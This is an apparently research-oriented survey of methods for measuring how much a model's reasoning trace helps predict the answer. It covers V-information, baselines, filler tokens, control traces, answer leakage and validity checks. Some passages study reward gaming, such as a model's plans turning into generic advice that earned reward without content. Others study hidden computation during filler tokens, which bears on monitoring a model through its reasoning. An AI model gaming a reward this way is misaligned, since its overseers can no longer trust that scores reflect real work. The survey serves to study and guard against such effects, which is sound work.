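*Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) makes a similar switch. It sets out to train a model to maximise the conditional mutual information between its trace and the dataset's answer, while keeping the trace short. The model writes the trace from the prompt alone, so this quantity is zero whatever it writes. The paper's derivation does not give zero because it uses a formula that holds only if the model itself produced the answer. The error matters little in practice, because the reward used in training is a point for a correct final answer, minus a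 penalty for each token based on how surprising it is. With a mild penalty, the small model DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 1.5 percentage points in average accuracy and wrote traces about 24% shorter.

For some purposes, the model's own answer is the right one to study. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the mutual information between that answer and the trace to investigate whether people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

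### Information that a limited predictor can use

Shannon's theory doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes it a poor description of mathematics, where people derive new knowledge from axioms they already have.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted messages to illustrate the problem. An encrypted message holds as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because an observer with unlimited computation could break the code. The decrypted text is far more useful to an observer with limited computation.

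Their solution is to replace the ideal predictor with a set of permitted predictors, called a predictive family and written V. Each predictor f takes an input, or no input at all, and gives a probability to every possible answer. For an input X and an answer Y, the definitions are:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

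The symbol ∅ means no input. The first quantity is the V-entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains for the best permitted predictor. The second is the usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible function, the two reduce to Shannon's entropy and mutual information.

To measure what a trace adds, the comparison has to start from the question. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied the necessary version while studying how much the inner layers of a language model show about a word's grammatical role beyond what the word itself shows. With T for the trace, it becomes:

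I_V(T → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, T)

Hewitt and colleagues prove that the usable information is zero if the trace T is independent of the question and the answer taken together. A trace about 347 × 286 depends on the question, so their result does not apply and the usable information can be positive.

How much of it there is depends on the predictive family. Suppose a trace lists the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 but does not add them up. Suppose also that a predictor unable to work out the answer spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 plausible numbers, which leaves 6.9 nats of uncertainty. If the same holds for many such problems, three families give these results:

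| What the predictors can do | V-entropy without the trace | V-entropy with the trace | Usable information in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy numbers | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Copy and add | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Copy, add and multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trace helps only predictors that can add but cannot multiply. Enlarging the family of predictors never raises a V-entropy, but usable information is the difference between two V-entropies, so it can rise or fall as the predictors improve. A small gain may therefore mean that the scoring model is too weak to follow the trace or did not need it.

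The middle row also shows how computation can increase usable information. The partial products follow from the question, yet predictors that can only add do much better once they have them. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, says that there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and does not extend to V-information.

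V-information also does not show why a trace helped. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two competing explanations. The trace may help because it states useful facts and intermediate results, or because its extra tokens give the model more steps of computation before it answers. Either would lower the V-entropy, so telling them apart requires replacing the trace with other texts and comparing the results.

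### From the average to a single trace

V-information is an average over many cases, while the log-probability gain gives a value for each one. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a pointwise form to find out which examples in a dataset are hard for a given model:

pointwise V-information = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

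Here g′ is the best predictor in the family when it has the input, and g is the best without it. Averaging the formula over the whole distribution gives the V-information. If we give both predictors the question x and use the trace t as the input, the formula becomes log g′[x, t](y) − log g[x](y). This is the log-probability gain, except that g and g′ may be different predictors.

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model with the inputs and another without them, so that each is close to the best for its condition. Studies of traces usually prompt a single model with and without the trace, and don't fine-tune it for either condition. If that model has learned to reason before answering, it may do badly when it has to answer at once, and a copy fine-tuned to answer directly might give the correct answer a higher probability. The measured fall in perplexity would then overstate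 the usable information in the trace. If the model were poor at reading traces, the fall would understate that information.

### What negative gains mean

The most obvious cause of a negative gain is a mistake in the reasoning, such as the slip that leads to 98,242. The reference answer may also be wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest values in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and found that some of those sentences had the wrong label. If a dataset gave 99,224 as the answer to 347 × 286, a correct trace would get a negative gain.

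Individual values can be negative even when the evidence is good and the predictor is ideal. Suppose someone who has seen the answer to the smudged problem reports whether the missing digit is even or odd, and is right nine times in ten. A correct report raises the probability of the right product from 0.1 to 0.18, a gain of 0.59 nats. A wrong one lowers it to 0.02, a loss of 1.61 nats. On average, the reports still give a gain of 0.37 nats.

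Unlike the average fall in perplexity, V-information cannot be negative. Xu and colleagues ensure this through a requirement called optional ignorance, which says that for any prediction a member of the family can make, some member must make that prediction whatever the input. The best predictor in the family can then ignore an input that does not help. A single fixed language model does not have this option, because every token in its context can affect its predictions. This is how the untrained model's plans in Gurung and Lapata's study could have a slightly negative average value. The plans' V-information could not have been below zero, and a model better at using or ignoring them might have gained from the same text.

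How closely such scores agree between models depends on the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the pointwise values that several models gave to the same examples. The correlation between models was above 0.80 on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. These values are for ordinary inputs rather than reasoning traces, but a trace's score depends on the scoring model for the same reason.

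## Choosing the comparison text and the scoring model

The log-probability gain can be large because the answer scores high with the trace or because it scores low without it. If the score without the trace is low only because that prompt has an unusual form, the gain is weak evidence that the reasoning helped.

### Ways to leave out the trace

The simplest method is to delete the trace and put the reference answer straight after the question. However, many reasoning models have learned to begin every response with a thinking block, which is reasoning written between an opening and a closing tag. After a question alone, such a model assigns nearly all its probability to the opening tag, so every answer gets a low probability, whether it is right or wrong.

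Some researchers therefore keep the tags with nothing between them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes this approach in Qwen3, a family of open models that can respond with or without thinking. When a user switches thinking off, the software inserts an empty block, and the model is trained to respond directly after it. Models without that training sometimes get a dummy thought instead, such as the template in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

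A model can still reason in its response when its thinking is switched off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, switched off thinking in three Qwen3 models and had another model judge the responses. It found that 92% to 100% of them contained reasoning, written after the empty block. The dummy-thought template even includes a request for step-by-step reasoning in the question. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models that skip the block match or beat the same models with thinking when they get many attempts at a problem. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports similar accuracy with and without thinking on the easier levels of a mathematics test. Both papers compare a long trace with a shorter written solution, so neither shows that a model can do without reasoning.

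When a researcher scores a reference answer, the model can't add working of its own. But if the model usually writes out a solution after an empty reasoning block, it may still give a bare answer in that position a low probability, even when it could have worked the answer out.

Another option is to tell the model not to think, as in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses to such questions from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Examples set the format more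 firmly than instructions. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) shows the model ten problems, each followed immediately by its answer, and where possible begins the model's response with "Answer:".

The most thorough method is to fine-tune a separate copy of the model to answer directly. This comes closest to measuring usable information, but it requires an extra round of training, during which the copy may gain or lose other abilities.

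The measured benefit of thinking can depend heavily on the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 problems from MATH. A version trained on responses with and without thinking scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off. A version trained only on responses without thinking scored 53.1%. Thinking therefore adds about 9 points over the first version's score without thinking, and 33 over the second version's score. Neither baseline is free of reasoning, because the first version still wrote almost 3,000 tokens per problem with thinking off, and the second wrote 430.

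### When the prompt is unfamiliar

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options. Straight after the question, a model gives 0.6 of its probability to words that would begin an explanation and 0.1 to each of the four letters, so it has no preference among the options. After a trace, it gives the letters 0.98 in total, and three quarters of that goes to the correct one. The correct letter's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.735, a gain of 2.0 nats, which splits into two parts:

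gain = log(0.98 / 0.40) + log(0.75 / 0.25) = 0.90 + 1.10

The 0.90 nats come from the model being more likely to answer with a letter at all, and only the 1.10 nats come from it favoring the right letter over the others. Any text that made a letter the natural next token, even a trace about another question, would have produced the 0.90 nats.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues found signs of this in real models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They cut traces off at each tenth of their length, made the model answer with one letter, and recorded how much probability went to anything other than the option letters. This share generally fell in the Qwen3 models as the supplied trace got longer, but it was low from the start in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. A gain of the same size could therefore mean different things in the two families.

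For multiple-choice questions, the remedy is to divide the correct letter's probability by the total probability of all the answer letters, in both conditions. Open-ended questions have no complete list of possible answers, but a researcher can score a few wrong answers of the same form. If a trace for 17 × 24 makes the wrong answers 398 and 412 more probable as well as the correct answer, 408, at least part of the gain comes from the format.

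### When the trace disturbs the format

A helpful trace can also produce a negative measured gain if it changes how the model formats its answer. Suppose the model gives "408" a probability of 0.05 directly after the question. After a correct trace, it gives 0.97 to the LaTeX command that draws a box around a result and only 0.02 to a bare "408". The measured gain is −0.92 nats, although the model would put 408 in the box almost every time.

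In Ballon and colleagues' experiments, the box command appeared in 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces and biased the forced one-letter answer towards A, so the model did worse after its complete traces than after the first 90% of them. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, may show a related effect. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 with thinking off and 0.82 with it on, and parsing errors did not cause the difference. The paper's explanation is that traces make the form of the answer more variable, which hurts on tasks the model can already do. This is an interpretation, and the traces may also have contained mistakes.

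A researcher can reduce both kinds of format problem by putting the same lead-in, such as "The answer is", before the reference answer in both conditions. The researcher can also score the reference answer in each form the model commonly uses and add up the probabilities.

### Control traces

Even with the format fixed, a gain may come from the extra computation that any text allows, or from a writing style that prompts more careful answers. Researchers replace the trace with a control trace to separate these effects from the effect of its content.

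Ballon and colleagues used three controls, each as long as the trace it replaced. They tested five models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on the 12,032 questions of the broader MMLU-Pro. The table gives the range of results, relative to accuracy without any trace:

| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy, in points | What the real trace must beat it to rule out |
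|---|---|---|
| Real trace | +18.1 to +33.1 | |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 | Length and position alone |
| Trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 | The general form of reasoning |
| Real trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 | The right words and numbers, in any order |

The real traces did significantly better than every control, so most of their benefit came from coherent text about the question at hand. The shuffled traces kept some of the benefit, possibly because a shuffled trace still contains the answer if the original stated it.

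A trace written for another question fills the thinking block in the usual way, so an unfamiliar prompt does not distort the comparison. But the trace can mislead the model, and then it is a poor baseline. If a real trace raises accuracy 20 points above the no-trace level and the unrelated one lowers it by 15, the difference between them is 35 points, which overstates what the real trace contributed. Liu and colleagues, who take their unrelated traces from a different task, add an instruction telling the model to write only irrelevant reasoning. This prepares the model for the unrelated text, but it is another change to the prompt.

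### Filler tokens

Filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, is the control with the least content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows that a model can learn to use it. Filler was long thought not to help ordinary language models, and the paper cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than without it.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, on a problem called 3SUM. The model sees a list of multi-digit items and has to say whether any three of them sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. With lists of twelve items, it was right 100% of the time after a row of filler dots and 66% of the time without them, which was close to chance. On a simpler task about pairs, the best runs reached 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

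The model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions whose steps could all be done in parallel. When later steps in those solutions depended on earlier results, filler didn't help in eight of nine runs. Theory also suggests that filler lets a model do more work in parallel but still limits it to problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle. A long enough written trace can let a model solve problems outside that class, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step.

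Pfau and colleagues also chose their baseline carefully. For the main 3SUM comparison, they trained separate models to answer immediately, rather than removing the dots from a model that had learned with them. They gave these separate models 25 passes through the data instead of 5.

Many large models now benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 competition mathematics problems without reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when a count from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Stating each problem five times worked equally well. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger effects in open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

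Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states and found that a model can do part of a sum while reading the filler dots. In sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, they could read the intermediate value from the states at the dots. When they copied those states from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

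Filler can also lower accuracy, or raise it for reasons other than work on the question. In Greenblatt's tests on generated arithmetic, using counting as filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tests 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered accuracy most without worked examples in the prompt raised it most with five or ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruit cut accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, as the model abandoned its short answer format and wrote at length. In one setting, filler still helped when the researchers prevented its positions from drawing on any earlier text, so that benefit cannot have come from work on the question.

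If a trace lowers answer perplexity more than filler of the same length does, the trace has done more than give the model extra tokens. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because filler may itself lower perplexity by allowing hidden computation or raise it by disrupting the format. Testing several kinds of filler is therefore safer than relying on one.

### Changing the answer instead

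The same logic applies if we hold the trace fixed and change the answer. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, needed such a control when they trained a model with the story-writing reward from Gurung and Lapata's study. The model's reasoning became repetitive and turned into generic writing advice, for example that the chapter is interesting. Such advice can make almost any chapter a little easier to predict, so the model can earn a reward without saying anything about the story.

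Their revised reward subtracts half of the improvement that the same plan gives to a random chapter from another book:

reward = I(real chapter) − 0.5 × I(chapter from another book)

Here I is the percent improvement. A plan of generic advice that improves both chapters by 1% now gets a reward of 0.5, while a plan that improves only the real chapter by 1% gets 1. Training ranks several plans for the same chapter against one another, and it scores them all with the same random chapter so that no plan ranks higher because it happened to get a more favorable one.

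The plans' vocabulary became much more varied. Their type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose from 0.046 to 0.136. The ratio for the reasoning before the plans rose less, from 0.072 to 0.087. The ratio does not measure whether the plans were good.

As a side effect, the subtraction rewards plans that make the other book's chapter harder to predict. Naming the novel's characters might be enough to earn this reward, since those names are unlikely to occur in another book. Gurung and colleagues suggest drawing the comparison chapter from the same book, which would require more specific plans. They note that this might also discourage the model from mentioning true facts about characters who appear in both chapters.

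### Which model does the scoring

If the model that wrote the trace also does the scoring, the gain shows whether the trace helps that model. This suits a researcher who wants to know how much a finished model benefits from its reasoning. It is less informative during training, when the model is changing. The gain may then rise because the traces improve, because the model gets better at using them, or because it gets worse at answering without them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues score the no-trace condition with a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, so their gain also includes any difference between the two scorers.

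Gurung and colleagues score traces with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Because the scoring model stays the same, a rise in the gain on the same questions has to come from the traces. Freezing it also prevents the model writing the traces and the model scoring them from jointly learning a shorthand that only they can use. However, the frozen copy may be unable to use a trace that helps the trained model.

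Scoring with an outside model tests whether the trace helps models other than the one that wrote it. Using a weaker model tests whether the trace spells out enough steps, which matters when training a small model on a large model's traces. A stronger model may already give the answer low perplexity without the trace, in which case even an excellent trace gets a low score.

A stronger scorer may also repair a faulty trace. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces after which one model had answered wrongly and gave them to other, mostly stronger, models. On GPQA Diamond, the table shows how often those models gave the correct answer or repeated the mistake when they had to answer immediately:

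| Share of the faulty trace supplied | Correct answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% to 34% | 28% to 51% |
| 80% | 16% to 25% | 50% to 66% |

The ranges cover different pairs of models. The second model's tendency to repeat the mistake is useful for grading traces, because the faulty trace then rightly gets a poor score. It is more of a problem when the second model answers correctly despite the faulty trace, because the trace can then get credit for the scorer's own ability. Subtracting the no-trace score removes that credit only if the scorer would have been just as confident without the trace.

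### What to disclose with a result

Anyone who publishes a gain should give enough detail for readers to check these explanations:

- the exact text between the question and the answer in both conditions, including tags, instructions, examples and lead-in, and whether the model had training on the no-trace format;
- both scores as well as the difference, and for multiple-choice questions the share of probability that went to valid options;
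- the kind and length of every control trace, with its score relative to no trace at all;
- the source and weight of any control answer, with its improvement reported separately;
- the name and version of the scoring model, its relation to the model that wrote the traces, and whether it scored both conditions.

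## Traces that reveal the answer without sound reasoning

Answer perplexity depends only on how probable the reference answer is after the trace. A trace can raise that probability by deriving the answer, or by stating or hinting at it without deriving it, which researchers call answer leakage.

### Four traces for one question

Suppose a school orders 23 boxes of 36 pencils and hands out 150. The question is how many are left, and the reference answer is 678. The probabilities below are made up and assume the answer is a single token. Without a trace, the scoring model gives 678 a probability of 0.05, or a perplexity of 20.

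| Trace | Text | Probability of 678 | Answer perplexity | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | 23 × 36 = 828, and 828 − 150 = 678. | 0.97 | 1.03 | 2.97 |
| Bare statement | The answer is 678. | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| Invalid derivation | 23 × 36 = 818, and 818 − 150 = 678. | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.94 |
| Slip in the last line | 23 × 36 = 828, and 828 − 150 = 668. | 0.02 | 50 | −0.92 |

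The invalid derivation gives 23 × 36 as 818 instead of 828, then 818 − 150 as 678 instead of 668, so the two mistakes cancel out. It still scores almost as well as the valid derivation and the bare statement, and each of the three lowers answer perplexity by about 95%. In all three, 678 appears just before the model has to predict the answer. Copying a nearby number is much easier for a language model than arithmetic, so the earlier steps hardly affect the prediction. Averaging over more traces would not help, because the formula does not depend on whether one step follows from another.

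The trace with the slip gets the multiplication right but scores worse than no trace. The score fairly predicts the model's answer but undervalues the reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that training on solutions with wrong final answers can still improve a model. They trained three small models on a larger model's solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy rose from near zero to between 16% and 21% with solutions that ended wrongly, and to between 34% and 38% with solutions that ended correctly. The flawed solutions may have helped partly because they contain sound steps and partly because model-written text resembles what the small models already produce, so the result does not show how many of the steps were sound.

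### How much depends on the stated answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split traces from three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models more and more of each trace. In one condition, the weaker models had to answer immediately, much as a scoring model does when the reference answer follows the trace. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of the first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. (This figure leaves out cases where the stronger model was wrong or the weaker one never succeeded.)

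The pattern differed on other tasks. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many components, 40.1% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the complete answer. By then, however, the trace had given 82.8% of the components on average, so a trace can reveal an answer piece by piece.

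When the weaker models could continue reasoning before answering, 88% of their first successes on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. The early parts of the traces therefore contained useful work, but a model that had to answer immediately could rarely use it. For problems like these, most of the fall in answer perplexity probably comes when the answer appears, and a trace that contained the answer without the work would produce much the same fall.

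### Why deleting the answer is not enough

A complete derivation normally ends by stating its result, so leaking the answer is harmful only when the trace states it without deriving it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, where people explain how two sentences are logically related. They conclude that leakage does not by itself make an explanation bad.

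One simple remedy is to delete every mention of the answer and score what remains. This would work fairly well for the pencil question. The valid derivation would end with "828 − 150 =", and a model that can subtract would still favour 678. The bare statement would no longer help, and the invalid derivation would lead the model to 668.

Deleting the answer from the trace works here only because the deleted step was easy. If the question had been 23 × 36, deleting 828 would have removed the result of the only hard step. Deletion also breaks legitimate checks, such as "678 + 150 = 828", and removes numbers that happen to equal the answer but play another role. It also leaves in hints such as "two fewer than 680".

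Blanking out the words that reveal the answer can leave other clues. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blank before an English verb whose form does not fit the sentence. The blank probably hides a negation such as "did not". In the paper's pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues.

### Three corrections from research on explanations

Researchers who study rationales, which are written explanations of an answer, have developed several scores that try to allow for leakage.

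Hase and colleagues' score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), stops leaking explanations from dominating the average. It tests how well an explanation helps an observer predict the answer that a model gave, whether or not that answer was correct. The observer is a small language model, T5-Base, which predicts the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. The calculation then has three steps:

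1. Put an explanation in the leaking group if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone, and otherwise in the non-leaking group.
2. Within each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with the question and the explanation.
3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 make no difference. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but LAS is 15.

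On commonsense questions, human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points, and those generated by four methods ranged from −7.1 to 10.3. On sentence pairs, two of the methods let the observer predict the answer more than 99.8% of the time, yet their LAS values were only 4.3 and 6.7 points. Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but the LAS values for individual examples correlated less (0.29). Most disagreements about leakage were cases where the researchers noticed a leak that the model had missed.

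LAS would not distinguish between the first three pencil traces. The observer could predict 678 from any of them, so all three would be in the leaking group with the same value. LAS also gives the non-leaking group half the weight even when that group is small, and it is undefined if every explanation leaks.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change the baseline instead. They compare each explanation with a vacuous one that merely joins the question and the answer into a sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If r is the explanation, b the vacuous sentence and y the answer, the score is:

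REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The model g is fine-tuned to predict the answer with the explanation, and g′ without it. An explanation that only repeats the question and answer adds nothing to b, so it should score close to zero.

On ECQA, another set of commonsense questions with explanations, human explanations scored 0.79. Explanations from a model that had to produce both the explanation and the answer scored 0.56 to 0.58. Vacuous sentences scored low on REV but high on LAS. Crowdworkers rated explanations from four sources for 230 questions, and the sources ranked in the same order by average rating as by REV.

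REV does not test whether an explanation is true or its answer correct. Chen and colleagues also applied it to the reasoning of GPT-3 and LaMDA, scoring how well the reasoning supported whatever answer each model gave. LaMDA's average score was higher than GPT-3's (0.99 against 0.92), although it answered fewer questions correctly (59% against 77%). Within each model, scores were similar for right and wrong answers.

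Another difficulty is that the baseline already contains the answer. For the pencil question, a scoring model could copy 678 from the vacuous sentence, so even the valid derivation would add almost nothing. REV's evaluator also never sees the question separately from the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues found that an "explanation" consisting only of the question scored 0.436.

Their own method, RORA, trains an evaluator to ignore the words that leak:

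1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the researchers identify the words it relies on. Such a model can hardly follow an argument, so those words are probably giveaways.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. An explanation that ends "The answer is True" also gets a version that ends "The answer is False", while the correct answer stays the same.
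3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features that predict the answer in some versions but not in others. This pushes it to ignore the rewritten words.

The final score is a log-probability gain, with this evaluator reading the question and explanation and an ordinary one reading only the question. The researchers tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation for that question states that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

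| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Vacuous sentence | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The top row shows the measure this literature starts from, and the results match what the pencil example suggests. Stating the answer alone gains 0.673 nats, more than five times as much as the human explanation. This is close to the maximum for a yes/no question, since going from a coin toss to certainty gains 0.69 nats. Under RORA, adding the answer to the human explanation makes almost no difference, and the answer alone scores much lower.

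RORA scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. But the raters had instructions to ignore factual errors, so this agreement doesn't show that RORA recognises true explanations. RORA measures how informative an explanation is, and Jiang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly address factual accuracy or consistency. RORA also needs a training set of similar explanations and a rewritten version for each possible answer, so it is awkward to use on problems whose answer could be any number.

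### Newer tests

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* presents a more recent test, Sufficiency of Reasoning, which uses a strong general-purpose model instead of a specially trained evaluator. After every exact mention of the original model's own final answer is deleted from the trace, GPT-4o mini tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace passes if both attempts give the same answer.

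In the pencil example, the bare statement should fail, because removing the number leaves nothing useful. The trace with the slip in its last line should pass, because deleting 668 leaves "828 − 150 =", from which the verifier can work out 678 with or without the question. Good work that scores badly on answer perplexity can therefore still pass this test.

The invalid derivation might also pass, if the verifier used the faulty product and answered 668 both times. The paper describes the test as permissive because a trace can pass without necessary steps. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, a model's average score fell on 17 of 40 tasks, in some cases to nearly zero, because its traces had become too vague for the verifier to use.

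*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large fall in answer perplexity as a sign of a leaked answer. It trains one model to reword questions so that another can solve them more easily. The rewording model loses part of its reward if the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after rewording exceeds a threshold. That makes sense for a reworded question, which should not contain the solution. The same rule would not distinguish sound traces from unsound ones, because the ratio is about 19 or 20 for the valid derivation, the bare statement and the invalid derivation.

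### Traces written with the answer in view

Leakage is a particular risk when the writer of a trace already knows the answer, which is common when producing training data. When a model fails to solve a problem, some methods show it the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and train on that reasoning.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such traces affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of solutions to 935 mathematics problems. For the first set it saw only the problem, and for the second it also saw the answer and was asked to reach it. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

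| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so only the solutions written with the answer in view did harm, and they lowered the score a great deal. These solutions were shorter than the others, but cutting the others to the same length still gave a score of 95.0%.

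The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the harmful solutions, compared with 26.6% of the solutions written without access to the answer. Training only on the harmful solutions where the answer appeared this early lowered scores by 29.8 points relative to training on solutions to the same problems written without access to the answer. Training on the remaining harmful solutions lowered scores by 8.6 points.

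The loss came more from asking the model to argue towards the answer than from showing it the answer. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive it first, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two more neutral instructions reduced it to about one point. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on multiple-choice tests, where the model can select an option without writing a derivation.

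A filter that checks only the final answer cannot detect this damage, because every solution in both sets passes it. Answer perplexity is unlikely to detect it either, since a trace that states the answer early makes the answer easy to predict.

Selecting traces by perplexity could even increase leakage. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) built 20,000 traces by working backwards from finished stories, essays and other texts. A model drafts a plan for a text, then rewrites the plan segment by segment while it has access to the finished text. For each segment, the algorithm keeps the version that gives the finished text the lowest perplexity.

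The prompt forbids copying from the text, but selecting candidates by perplexity favors copying, because any name or plot detail that slips into a candidate makes the text easier to predict. The fall in perplexity during this search therefore reflects both better planning and copied detail. The traces were still useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them and other reasoning data beat strong open models on writing tests. This need not conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, because writing a story does not require deriving one correct answer.

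### Checking validity separately

A validity check assesses the steps themselves. For the pencil question, it would accept the valid derivation, find no reasoning in the bare statement, flag both mistakes in the invalid derivation and credit the multiplication in the last trace. A researcher could then report the log-probability gain separately for valid and invalid traces. If the gain were the same for both groups, a large gain would not be evidence of sound reasoning.

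The most exact checks of reasoning traces use artificial problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records which quantities each step should use. They trained a small model only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, its correct answers almost always came with valid traces, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces.

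More than half of these invalid traces used the wrong quantities but had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would have passed them. In one of the paper's examples, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total, because both numbers are 21.

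This checker tests which quantities a step combines but not whether the step should add or multiply them, so a trace can pass and still reach a wrong answer. A trace that fails the check may also still be useful to the model. A second model trained on lightly shuffled traces answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, even though none of its traces passed. The model trained on intact traces answered 58.0% correctly.

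For ordinary problems, researchers often use another language model as the judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) audits correct solutions to difficult science problems for shortcuts such as guess-and-verify, in which a model proposes an answer and then tests it. The judge's instructions are about 1,900 words long and include rules on disclosure and exemptions. Some such rules are hard to avoid, because testing candidates is a good way to solve some equations but a poor substitute for a derivation when the question asks for one. Two judges with different rules could therefore disagree about the same trace even if both read it correctly.

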